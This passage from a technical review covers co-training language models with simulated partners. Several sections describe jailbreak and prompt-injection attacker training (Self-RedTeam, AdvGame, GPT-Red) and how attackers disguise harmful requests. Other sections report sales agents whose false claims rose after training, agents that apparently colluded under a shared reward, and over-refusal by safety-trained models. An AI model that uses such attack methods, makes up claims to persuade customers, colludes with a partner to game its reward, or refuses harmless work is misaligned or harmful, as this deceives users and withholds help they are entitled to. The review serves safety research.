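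The clearest failure was on CraigslistBargain, where a seller trained for 40 rounds to resist accepted deals that suited the buyer more often than a seller that only imitated people. Liu and colleagues therefore swapped the labels and reported the trained seller as the soft one. Only 11% of the 4-billion-parameter MASP buyer's successes against the trained seller passed the rationality check, compared with 42% against the imitation seller. The trained seller may have accepted these deals more often because its reward depended on its estimated state of mind and not on the price, so it could sound unmoved and still take the offer. A developer can catch this problem early by testing each new version of the user on an old system whose weights never change. If that system starts to do better, the user has become less resistant.

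## Training an attacker and a safety-trained model together

In MASP, the system had to give a simulated donor a good reason to agree, and the donor was free to refuse. With a malicious user the roles are reversed, because the user presses for something harmful and the system should refuse. Work on this problem calls the user the attacker and the system the defender. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful answer. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and also for answering harmless ones, since otherwise it could earn full reward by refusing everything.

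### Attackers that repeat themselves

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed model, with a classifier supplying the reward. Attackers trained this way tend to find something that works and repeat it, as EMBER's adversaries later did. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that without the part of the reward that favoured variety, the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, whether it was trained to elicit toxic text or falsehoods.

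*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed paying the attacker for novelty. If x is the attack, y the target's reply and z the attacker's own instructions, the attacker's policy π maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

R is the harmfulness of the reply. The second term keeps the attacker close to its original model, so its text stays readable. The third is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write, and each B in the last term rewards a different kind of novelty. Suppose a familiar attack scores 0.9 for harm and nothing for novelty, while a new one scores 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for novelty. Ignoring the middle terms, the new attack has the higher total, 1.0 against 0.9, even though it draws a less harmful reply.

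Novelty rewards don't always keep attacks varied. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that attackers trained to maximize harmfulness still lose variety, so its method relaxes that goal to leave more room for novelty. Another remedy is to train the target too. Once the target resists a repeated attack, the attacker stops earning reward for it and has to find another.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together using a method called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025. A single model plays both sides. As attacker, it rewrites a plain request, either to disguise the aim of a harmful one or to make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. It then answers the rewritten request as defender. Each game consists of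 one message and one reply.

The WildGuard classifier labels whether the request and the reply were harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses r_harm depending on whether its reply was harmful, and r_refusal depending on whether its choice to refuse or answer was appropriate. The attacker gets the opposite reward. With both amounts set to 1 for illustration, the rewards are as follows.

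| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, if r_harm and r_refusal are equal, the defender scores no worse for a harmful answer to a harmless request than for a needless refusal. If r_harm is larger, every harmful reply gets a negative score and every harmless reply a positive one.

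The attacker also earns a reward when the classifier gives the rewritten request the same label as the original. Without this reward, the attacker could turn every harmless request into a harmful one, and the defender would have no harmless requests from which to learn when not to refuse.

Before each message, the model writes reasoning that is hidden from the other role and the classifier. The attacker can use it to plan how to disguise a request, and the defender can use it to work out what a request is for before replying. Both roles receive a small reward for following the required format. Because one network learns from both roles' opposing rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical.

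The 26,000 starting requests were half harmful and half harmless, and the attacker rewrote half of each kind. The game made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate against GPT-4o on a general instruction test fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained it on 30,000 examples of harmless requests, with answers and reasoning written by the original model. Its win rate then rose to 38.1%.

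### Training one side or both

The central experiment compares Self-RedTeam with training only one of the two roles.

When only the attacker learned, it kept beating the fixed defender, but partly by straying from the requests it was meant to rewrite. The share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% fell under a single tactic. With joint training, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The jointly trained attacker's messages were also much harder for the original model to predict (a perplexity of 24.7, against 8.6), which Liu and colleagues count as a sign of novelty. Garbled messages would be hard to predict too, so the sorting by tactic is better evidence.

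When only the defender learned, it soon gave almost no harmful replies to its fixed training requests, but it did much worse on attacks it had not trained on. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model. The first four columns show the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer in each of four test collections, and the last shows the percentage of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model answered.

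| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 99.2 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 98.3 |
| Both roles | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 95.5 |
| Defender only, with chat examples | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.2 | 98.8 |
| Both roles, with chat examples | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 96.9 |

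Without the chat examples, the jointly trained model failed about half as often as the defender-only model, or less. Liu and colleagues recommend the version with chat examples, where the joint model's lead on WildJailbreak shrank from 24 points to 13 and its lead on DAN disappeared. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the recommended version led the defender-only model by eight points on WildJailbreak and two on WildGuardTest, and was marginally behind on the other two benchmarks.

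It isn't clear how much of the lead comes from having an attacker that learns. The paper's appendix describes the starting requests as plain, and only the methods with an attacker rewrote them. If so, the defender-only model never saw a disguised request in training, and a fixed set of disguised requests might have closed much of the gap. Joint training also produced 50% more training examples. The harmful requests in WildJailbreak, where the lead was largest, come from the same collection as the plain training requests, although the disguised versions were new.

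### Harmless requests that look harmful

Someone who asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer wants to stop a program, but a model trained to resist attacks may refuse to answer. This over-refusal is a drawback of safety training for ordinary users, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B show how large it can be. The last row of the table is for another defence, LLM-LAT, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of rewriting requests.

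| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
| Both roles, no hidden reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 | 98.5 |
| Both roles, hidden reasoning | 14.0 | 85.2 | 96.7 |
| Both roles, hidden reasoning and chat examples | 21.4 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| LLM-LAT | 13.8 | 82.4 | 0.4 |

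Without hidden reasoning, the jointly trained model answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The paper says its method raises this to 93.6% while preserving safety, and credits the hidden reasoning. But about eight points of that gain came with the chat examples. The model also gave far more harmful answers, 21.4% instead of 2.4%, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing fewer requests of every kind. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered harmless requests at nearly the same rate with hidden reasoning (95.5%) as without it (94.8%).

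Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on who the users are, so a bank and a cookery site would probably choose differently. Suppose 1,000 requests include 20 disguised harmful ones and 100 harmless ones that look suspicious. At the rates in the table, the version without hidden reasoning would refuse about 47 of those 100 harmless requests and give a harmful answer about once in every two such batches. Hidden reasoning alone would cut the needless refusals to about 15 but raise the harmful answers to about three per batch.

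The two tests of harmless requests can also give opposite results. XSTest consists of 250 short, handwritten questions, while WildJailbreak's requests are more elaborate. The model without hidden reasoning passed XSTest easily but failed WildJailbreak. LLM-LAT answered 82.4% of the WildJailbreak requests but only one XSTest question. A developer who ran only one of these tests could miss a serious problem, and neither test replaces a sample of harmless requests from the product's users.

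### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues justify joint training with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and zero or more for a safe one, even if it is only a refusal. By the theorem, if the two sides reach an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible request is safe.

The proof is short. Let A* and D* be the attacker and defender at equilibrium, and let V be the defender's expected reward. Suppose that D* gives an unsafe reply to just one request. An attacker that sent only that request would hold D* to −1, so A*, which cannot improve, must already hold it to −1 or lower. A defender that refused everything would score at least zero against A*, and D* cannot improve either, so it must score at least zero too. Together these give

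$$-1 \;\ge\; V(A^*, D^*) \;\ge\; V(A^*, \text{refuse everything}) \;\ge\; 0$$

which is impossible.

In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the classifier, so the guarantee doesn't cover requests that the classifier misjudges. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model is useful. If the attacker sends only requests for which no response scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything is at equilibrium. Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests to rule this out.

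The proof also assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each request, but chatbots usually sample their replies at random. With random replies, the proof bounds only the average score on a request that the equilibrium attacker never sends. A defender that gives a safe answer worth 0.5 two times in three, and an unsafe answer worth −1 the third time, averages zero and so satisfies the bound.

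In theory, a defender with fixed replies doesn't have to reach the equilibrium exactly, so training for a finite number of steps is less of a problem than it might seem. Suppose that neither side could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The same argument then puts V no higher than −1 + ε and no lower than −ε, which is still impossible if ε is less than a half. But ε has to cover every request that anyone could write, so to measure it a developer would have to find the worst one, which the attacker was meant to do.

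Self-RedTeam's training stopped after 200 updates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but they suggest that training came close to the safe region, because the defender's replies to its own attacker were almost all harmless by the end. The recommended 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. It had learned to resist the attacker it trained with, but the theorem requires resistance to all attackers. Strong Go programs, which also learned by self-play in a zero-sum game, have lost to adversaries trained to beat them.

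### Separate models and a different reward

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) disagree with two of Self-RedTeam's main choices. They argue that one network shouldn't play both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. They also object to the zero-sum reward, because an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

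The second objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam's rewards. If the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, a gibberish reply to a harmful request raises the attacker's reward from −2 to 0 in the illustration above. The same reply to a harmless request earns the defender the full reward, which is a flaw in the reward design but doesn't help the attacker.

AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. AdvGame generates the training conversations using running averages of both models' weights, which change more smoothly than the latest weights.

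Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam and AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, then changed AdvGame's features one at a time. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures because the two teams used different judges.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
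| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores replies singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training against an attacker that learned only to write in the right format still produced most of the improvement. On WildJailbreak, harmful answers fell from 69.6% to 16.6% with that attacker, and to 8.5%, about half as many, with one that learned to attack. On HarmBench, learning to attack made almost no difference. The way the judge compared replies and the use of running averages both mattered more than whether the attacker learned to attack. This is the best evidence in these papers on what a learning opponent adds, though it comes from one model and apparently one run of each version.

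AdvGame also held up better against attacks that adapt to the model under test. One such attack, PAIR, which rewrites its request after each failure, succeeded against Self-RedTeam's model in 37.2% of cases and against AdvGame's in 7.2%. GCG, which searches for strings of characters that needn't be readable, succeeded about equally often against both models (23.4% and 25.3%).

The effect on ordinary users depended on the model. AdvGame's Qwen model answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 100%. Its Llama model answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%, which seems too large a drop for the paper to describe as slight. On XSTest, the Llama model answered slightly more often than before.

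### When both sides learn and the attacks still narrow

Liu and colleagues found that joint training kept attacks more varied than training the attacker alone did, but others have found that it doesn't keep them varied enough. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders at Microsoft with GRPO, and their attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. Two existing fixes that encourage varied word choice helped little or not at all. An attacker can keep changing its words while repeating the same trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that a reward for novelty has to compare strategies. *DACE* (2026) reports a similar collapse and describes how it sustains itself. A narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, which pushes the attacker back to the same few attacks, so training looks settled while most of the weaknesses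 remain.

The results may differ because the projects used different training algorithms and starting requests, and because hidden reasoning seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, joint training without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks. In any case, 4.6 effective tactics out of 35 is not many. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate, since that rate can fall either because the defender has improved or because the attacker has stopped exploring. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) proposes a related check, recording which attacks still work after the defender has been updated.

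The attacker's strength seems to matter as well as its variety. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion one, the same defender's harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. The defender also answered fewer harmless requests, 88.8% instead of 95.6%. If both sides started untrained, the defender got ahead of the attacker, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Training the attacker alone first avoided this. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% over three runs without this first stage, compared with 21.8% with it, but the runs varied so widely that the difference could be chance.

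OpenAI used more opponents in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the harmful instructions are usually hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Including many defenders, each good at resisting different attacks, pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. After training with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight.

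In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained with a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained with fixed ones. This agrees with Paulus and colleagues' result and has the same limitation. The fixed attackers in both experiments had never learned to attack, so the comparisons show that a trained attacker is better than an untrained one, but not that the two sides have to learn at the same time. Neither experiment includes a defender trained against a strong attacker that had finished learning, which would settle the question. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained without a learning defender became good mainly at beating the model they had practised on, but they don't publish those results.

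Most of this work also concerns single messages, although a malicious user of a dialogue system can build up to a request over several turns. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) notes that existing joint training has only limited coverage of multi-turn interactions and tool use. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers for conversations of up to five turns, and their larger one succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 90% of the time, compared with 79% in a single message. But the defenders they report had trained only on single messages, as had Self-RedTeam's. In Liu and colleagues' tests of their 14-billion-parameter model, joint training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which attacks in one message, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over three turns, only from 76% to 66%, a difference of five cases out of 50.

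## Checking the trained system against partners it has never met

A system's score against its training partner is a poor measure of what it has learned, because training optimizes that score. The training curve looks the same whether the system has become better at the task, learned to exploit the partner's quirks or settled with the partner on a private convention, such as saying the opposite of what they mean. To tell these apart, a developer needs a held-out partner that takes no part in training and shares no weights, prompts or reward with anything used in training.

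### Six simulators and six systems

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulated customers for the restaurant part of MultiWOZ and used reinforcement learning to train one system with each. Three of the customers followed a hand-written agenda, and three learned their behavior from human conversations. In each group, one customer wrote from templates, one reused sentences that people had written, and one generated its own text. After training, each system held 200 conversations with each customer. Each system also talked with 100 crowd workers, who reported whether it had solved their problem, with half a point for a partial solution.

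The table shows success rates in percent. The two middle columns leave out the customer that the system had trained with.

| Customer used in training | With that customer | Other five, average | Other five, worst | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 78.9 | 54.0 | 81.4 |
| Agenda, reused sentences | 90.0 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Agenda, generated text | 95.0 | 86.8 | 78.5 | 90.4 |
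| Learned, templates | 99.0 | 54.1 | 23.0 | 78.1 |
| Learned, reused sentences | 93.5 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 82.3 |
| Learned, generated text | 77.0 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 60.7 |

The system that scored 99% with its own customer succeeded in only 23% to 36% of conversations with the three agenda-based customers. Excluding the last system, which people also liked least, the ranking by first-column scores is almost the reverse of the ranking by people's reports. The average score with unfamiliar customers matched people's rankings better, since its top two systems were also people's top two. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, and many of the gaps between people's scores are within the margin of error. But a developer choosing among these five by their scores with their own training partners would have picked the one people found least helpful.

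Shi and colleagues traced the difference to gaps in the systems' experience. The agenda-based customers had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer. The learned customers had picked up the main paths through the human conversations and seldom asked, so the systems trained with them had little practice at answering. Varied wording also seems to have helped, since the agenda-based customer that reused people's sentences had the largest vocabulary of the six and trained the best system. Volunteers who read the customers' conversations much preferred the learned customer with templates, rating it 4.74 overall against 3.74, so the customer that readers prefer isn't necessarily the better training partner.

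These systems were small networks that chose among six actions. A current language model would handle a request for another restaurant, but its training partners have subtler gaps in their behaviour.

### Measuring the gap

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call the problem the static-counterpart mismatch. Write π₁ for the agent, π₂ for its frozen training partner, R₁(τ) for the agent's reward in conversation τ, and Π for the range of partners it will meet in use. The mismatch is

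$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_1,\pi_2)}\big[R_1(\tau)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2'\sim\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_1,\pi_2')}\big[R_1(\tau)\big]$$

which is the average reward in training minus the average reward in use.

Suppose a hotel agent has learned to announce that only one room is left. In half of its training conversations, the frozen customer books at once and the agent scores 1. In the other half, the customer asks a question and the agent scores 0.4, so its average is 0.7. If only 10% of new customers book at once, the average falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the mismatch is 0.24.

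An appendix to the paper proves that the mismatch always equals a covariance. For each conversation, let w be the number of times likelier it is with the new partners than with the training partner. Then

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}\big(R_1(\tau),\; 1-w(\tau)\big)$$

In the hotel example, w is 0.2 for the quick bookings and 1.8 for the conversations with a question, so the covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.24, as expected. The mismatch is positive when the agent earns its highest rewards in conversations that new partners seldom produce. The proof requires the training partner to have some chance, however small, of saying anything the new partners say. The paper states this condition backwards, but language models sampled in the ordinary way satisfy both versions.

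The mismatch is positive whenever the new customers are harder to please, even if the agent learned nothing specific to its training partner, yet the paper treats a positive mismatch as exploitation. A tester can distinguish exploitation from harder customers by running a second agent, which never met the training partner, with both sets of customers. If the second agent's score drops as much, the new customers are probably just harder to please.

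### Training both sides without mixing their rewards

Isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL) is a form of co-training applied mainly to telephone sales. A sales agent calls someone who has shown interest in a car and asks to add them on the messaging app WeChat. The agent and the customer are separate Qwen-3.5 models, each with either 4 or 9 billion parameters. Both train on the same conversations, but each has its own reward, GRPO advantages and optimiser, and each is updated only on the words it wrote.

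The separate advantages matter because the two rewards are on different scales. Suppose that over two calls to the same customer, the sales agent receives rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and the customer receives 0.8 and 0.9. Normalising each role separately compares the agent's calls with each other. Normalising jointly subtracts the mean of all four rewards, 0.575, from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation, 0.286.

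| Role and call | Reward | Advantage, separate | Advantage, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent, first call | 0.2 | −1 | −1.31 |
| Sales agent, second call | 0.4 | +1 | −0.61 |
| Customer, first call | 0.8 | −1 | +0.79 |
| Customer, second call | 0.9 | +1 | +1.14 |

Joint normalisation gives the better sales call a negative advantage, so training makes its words less likely. Training also reinforces the customer's worse call. The sales agent is penalised less for the better call than for the worse one, so some useful signal survives, but most of the update pushes the agent away from whatever it has just said. Self-RedTeam also reports that separate normalisation was critical for its attacker and defender.

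Two further measures keep the training stable. First, each side keeps a pool of its own earlier versions for the other side to practise against. In 70% of iterations both sides face the current version, in 20% the sales agent faces an earlier customer, and in 10% the customer faces an earlier sales agent. The earlier versions do not learn. Second, the customer updates half as often as the sales agent, with a tenth of its learning rate, so the sales agent's environment changes slowly.

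In this scheme, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores the customer on whether it behaves realistically and makes sensible decisions. The customer is not strictly an adversary, because it isn't rewarded for making the agent fail. It may still become harder to persuade, as the paper suggests, if realistic customers are harder to persuade than the original model.

### Results on sales calls

For the test, GPT-5.5 played customers from 500 written profiles, and each agent called every customer three times. The paper's headline figure is the share of customers who agreed in at least one of the three calls, but it also reports the shares who agreed in at least two and in all three. The average of these three shares is the success rate per call, which is easier to interpret. The table shows percentages for the 9-billion-parameter agents.

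| Training | Customers who agreed at least once | Success per call | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real sales calls only | 62.8 | 29.9 | 2.5 |
| Frozen Qwen customer | 78.8 | 42.9 | 13.5 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro customer | 84.6 | 52.9 | 9.9 |
| Three frozen customers in turn | 64.2 | 31.5 | 8.5 |
| IB-RL | 89.6 | 58.9 | 8.5 |

IB-RL beat the best agent trained with a frozen partner by 89.6% to 84.6%, or by six points per call. The difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of test customers, but the significance test doesn't account for luck in a single training run. The fairest measure of the value of a learning partner is IB-RL's lead over the agent trained with a frozen Qwen customer, because that customer was an ordinary fine-tuned one from the same model family. That lead is 16 points per call. Training with a much stronger frozen customer recovered ten of those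 points, so a developer who can't use co-training can get a good part of the benefit from a better frozen partner.

That advice fails for a weak learner such as the 4-billion-parameter agent, which began with almost no successes. It persuaded 37.2% of customers at least once after training with the frozen Qwen customer, 22.4% after training with DeepSeek and 53.4% after IB-RL. DeepSeek may have been so demanding that too many groups of calls contained only failures.

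The agent that trained with three frozen customers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model) did little better than the agent without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that variety can't replace a partner that learns, and suggest that what the agent learned from two of the customers interfered with what it learned from the third. TRIP's better results with 40 unchanging users are evidence against that conclusion, although its test users resembled those in training. In the IB-RL experiments, training with DeepSeek alone produced a much better agent than training with all three customers, and the three gave the agent similar average rewards in training (0.41, 0.34 and 0.33). This single run is weak evidence that variety does harm.

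### Collusion and collapse

Two variants of IB-RL show how co-training can go wrong when the agent and the customer share normalisation or rewards. With joint normalisation, the share of customers who agreed at least once fell from 89.6% to 78.8%. With a single shared reward, it fell to 38.0%, below the 62.8% achieved by an agent that had only imitated sales calls, and false claims rose to 23.9%. The paper attributes the second result to collusion, in which the agent and the customer found patterns of conversation that raised their shared reward without making the agent better at selling. This problem doesn't show up until the agent talks to a customer from outside the pair.

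Collusion may not be the whole explanation. Under a shared reward, the sales agent's reward also depends on how realistic the customer sounds, which the agent can barely control. That much noise might ruin the agent even if the two never develop a private convention. Whatever the cause, training with a shared reward worked worse than using no reinforcement learning at all.

A third variant kept the rewards separate but dropped both the pool of earlier partners and the staggered updates. Training looked healthy for about 25 iterations. Then the sales agent's reward fell and did not recover, and its messages turned into repetitive templates. The researchers stopped the run at iteration 39 of a planned 90. They had removed both measures at once to save computing time, so the experiment can't show which one prevents the collapse.

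### How new was the new customer?

GPT-5.5's customer shares no weights or prompt with the customers used in training, but its design resembles that of IB-RL's customer. Both keep running scores for willingness and patience, choose an action from a fixed list, and limit the change in willingness to between −0.20 and +0.15 per turn. A sales agent that had learned what changes these scores might do worse with a customer built differently. The frozen Qwen customer came from the same kind of training as IB-RL's, so this similarity does not obviously favour IB-RL over that baseline. But it makes all the success rates less informative about customers in general.

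False claims are a more serious concern. In an audit by GPT-5.5, the rate of false claims among the 4-billion-parameter agents was 10.3% before reinforcement learning and 28.6% after IB-RL. The 9-billion-parameter agent's rate rose from 2.5% to 8.5%. These figures are probably low, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to count only statements that contradict the known facts about the car. For example, it wouldn't count an invented service history if the listing didn't mention one.

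The simulated customer also has limited means of punishing such inventions. Its scoring rules raise willingness by 0.08 and trust by 0.07 when the agent offers concrete content or evidence. They penalise exaggerated guarantees and false claims of a lowest price, but leave other conflicts with the facts to the audit after the call. An agent that makes up a plausible mileage can therefore still gain from it, and the call counts as a success.

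During IB-RL training, Wang and colleagues repeatedly tested the sales agent with a fixed customer that had learned from real calls. The agent's success rose early and then declined, while that of an agent trained with a frozen partner rose and levelled off. They interpret the decline as a sign that the agent was adapting to a changing partner instead of memorising a fixed one. It could equally mean that the agent was getting worse with ordinary customers. The fixed customer was the study's closest match to the people in the original recordings, so the decline deserved more investigation.

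All the customers were simulated. Two trained annotators read 200 transcripts and judged whether the customer had really agreed to be contacted, and each matched the simulator's record in 92% of cases. This supports the way the researchers counted successes, but it is little evidence of whether a person on the telephone would have agreed.

IB-RL and MASP are not independent evidence for co-training either, because they share a corresponding author, Zecheng Lin. IB-RL comes from Dcar and ByteDance, while Liu and colleagues worked on MASP mainly at Dongchezu Technology, whose contact address in the paper includes the name Dcar.

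### Turning deals into points

The second test used Deal or No Deal, where a program can score the outcome without a judge. The paper reports how often each agent reached a deal and what share of its maximum points it got in those deals. An agent can raise the first figure by giving everything away and the second by walking out of every difficult negotiation, so their product shows better what the agent earned overall. The table gives this product on the game's ten-point scale for the 9-billion-parameter agents, with the percentage of deals in brackets. IB-RL has two rows because it trains two negotiators together.

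| Agent | Training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with frozen Qwen | 6.8 (89.7) | 2.9 (79.4) | 1.9 (59.6) | 3.4 (56.3) |
| Trained with frozen DeepSeek | 5.3 (86.4) | 5.2 (88.4) | 5.3 (86.4) | 3.0 (46.2) |
| IB-RL, first agent | 5.5 (97.4) | 5.6 (94.8) | 5.7 (98.4) | 5.0 (71.9) |
| IB-RL, second agent | 7.9 (97.4) | 6.3 (92.9) | 5.7 (92.7) | 4.9 (70.6) |

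According to the abstract, IB-RL reached a deal in 98.4% of its negotiations with DeepSeek, compared with 86.4% for the best agent trained with a frozen partner. In points, IB-RL led by only 5.7 to 5.3. The test was harder for IB-RL, because its agents had never negotiated with DeepSeek before, while the other agent had trained with it.

The agent trained with a frozen Qwen model earned 6.8 points from that partner but only 2.9 from GLM-5.2 and 1.9 from DeepSeek. The agent trained with frozen DeepSeek did about as well with GLM-5.2, which it had never met, as with its training partner. Its deal rate rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.4%, and its earnings barely changed. A strong frozen partner may have fewer quirks to exploit, or GLM-5.2 may have the same quirks as DeepSeek.

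The paper's evidence against this second agent is that it reached a deal in 46.2% of self-play negotiations. But a copy of the agent is not a held-out partner, and two stubborn bargainers can deadlock even if neither has learned anything odd. Even DeepSeek, with only a prompt, reached a deal with its own copy in 75.3% of negotiations. The IB-RL agents also reached fewer deals in self-play, about 71% compared with 93% to 98% with outside models. Their deal rate fell less than the second agent's, but the paper is wrong to say that agents trained with a changing partner show no such collapse.

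Co-training can also create a mismatch. The second IB-RL agent earned 7.9 points with the partner it had trained with, 6.3 with GLM-5.2 and 5.7 with DeepSeek. By the paper's formula, that is a gap of about two points, compared with less than 0.1 for the agent trained with frozen DeepSeek. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by only about five percentage points, so that measure alone would not reveal the mismatch. The second agent had apparently learned to exploit the first, which earned 5.5 points in the same negotiations.

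With partners they had not trained with, both IB-RL agents earned between 0.3 and 1.0 points more than either agent trained with a frozen partner. The 4-billion-parameter IB-RL agents had a similar lead, earning about 3.3 points against GLM-5.2, compared with 2.1 for the best rival. IB-RL therefore produced better negotiators, but not by removing the mismatch.

### An adversary trained after the defence is finished

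None of these held-out partners searched for the agent's weaknesses. GLM-5.2 negotiates the same way with every agent, so an agent can do well with it and still have a fault that an opponent looking for one would quickly find. The strictest check is to freeze the finished system and train a new adversary against it. The best evidence on what this check reveals comes from Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it couldn't see the weights. KataGo chooses a move by searching ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, it lost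 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary.

The adversary was trained with 14% as much computing power as KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo often doesn't detect until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. KataGo had learned by playing itself millions of times, and self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantees in zero-sum games like Go. Ordinary players, including professionals, had used the program for years, and no one had reported this weakness.

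KataGo's developer then started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a defended version searching 32 visits per move, but this test missed a remaining weakness. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move, using a slight variation of the same trick.

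*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. In the first, KataGo kept practising on known losing positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use. The table shows how often new or retrained adversaries won.

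| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | New trick with "gift" stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Last adversary in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Adversary from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | Adversary from outside the race | 4,096 | 4% |
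| Transformer | Original adversary, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The program that came out of the arms race beat all eight earlier adversaries, but the outsider won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the program's training compute. The outsider began as an early version of the original adversary and had seen none of the program's intermediate versions, yet it still found a ring attack. The attacks look much alike to a human player and are equally easy to stop, but the program's learned defence against one ring did not carry over smoothly to the next.

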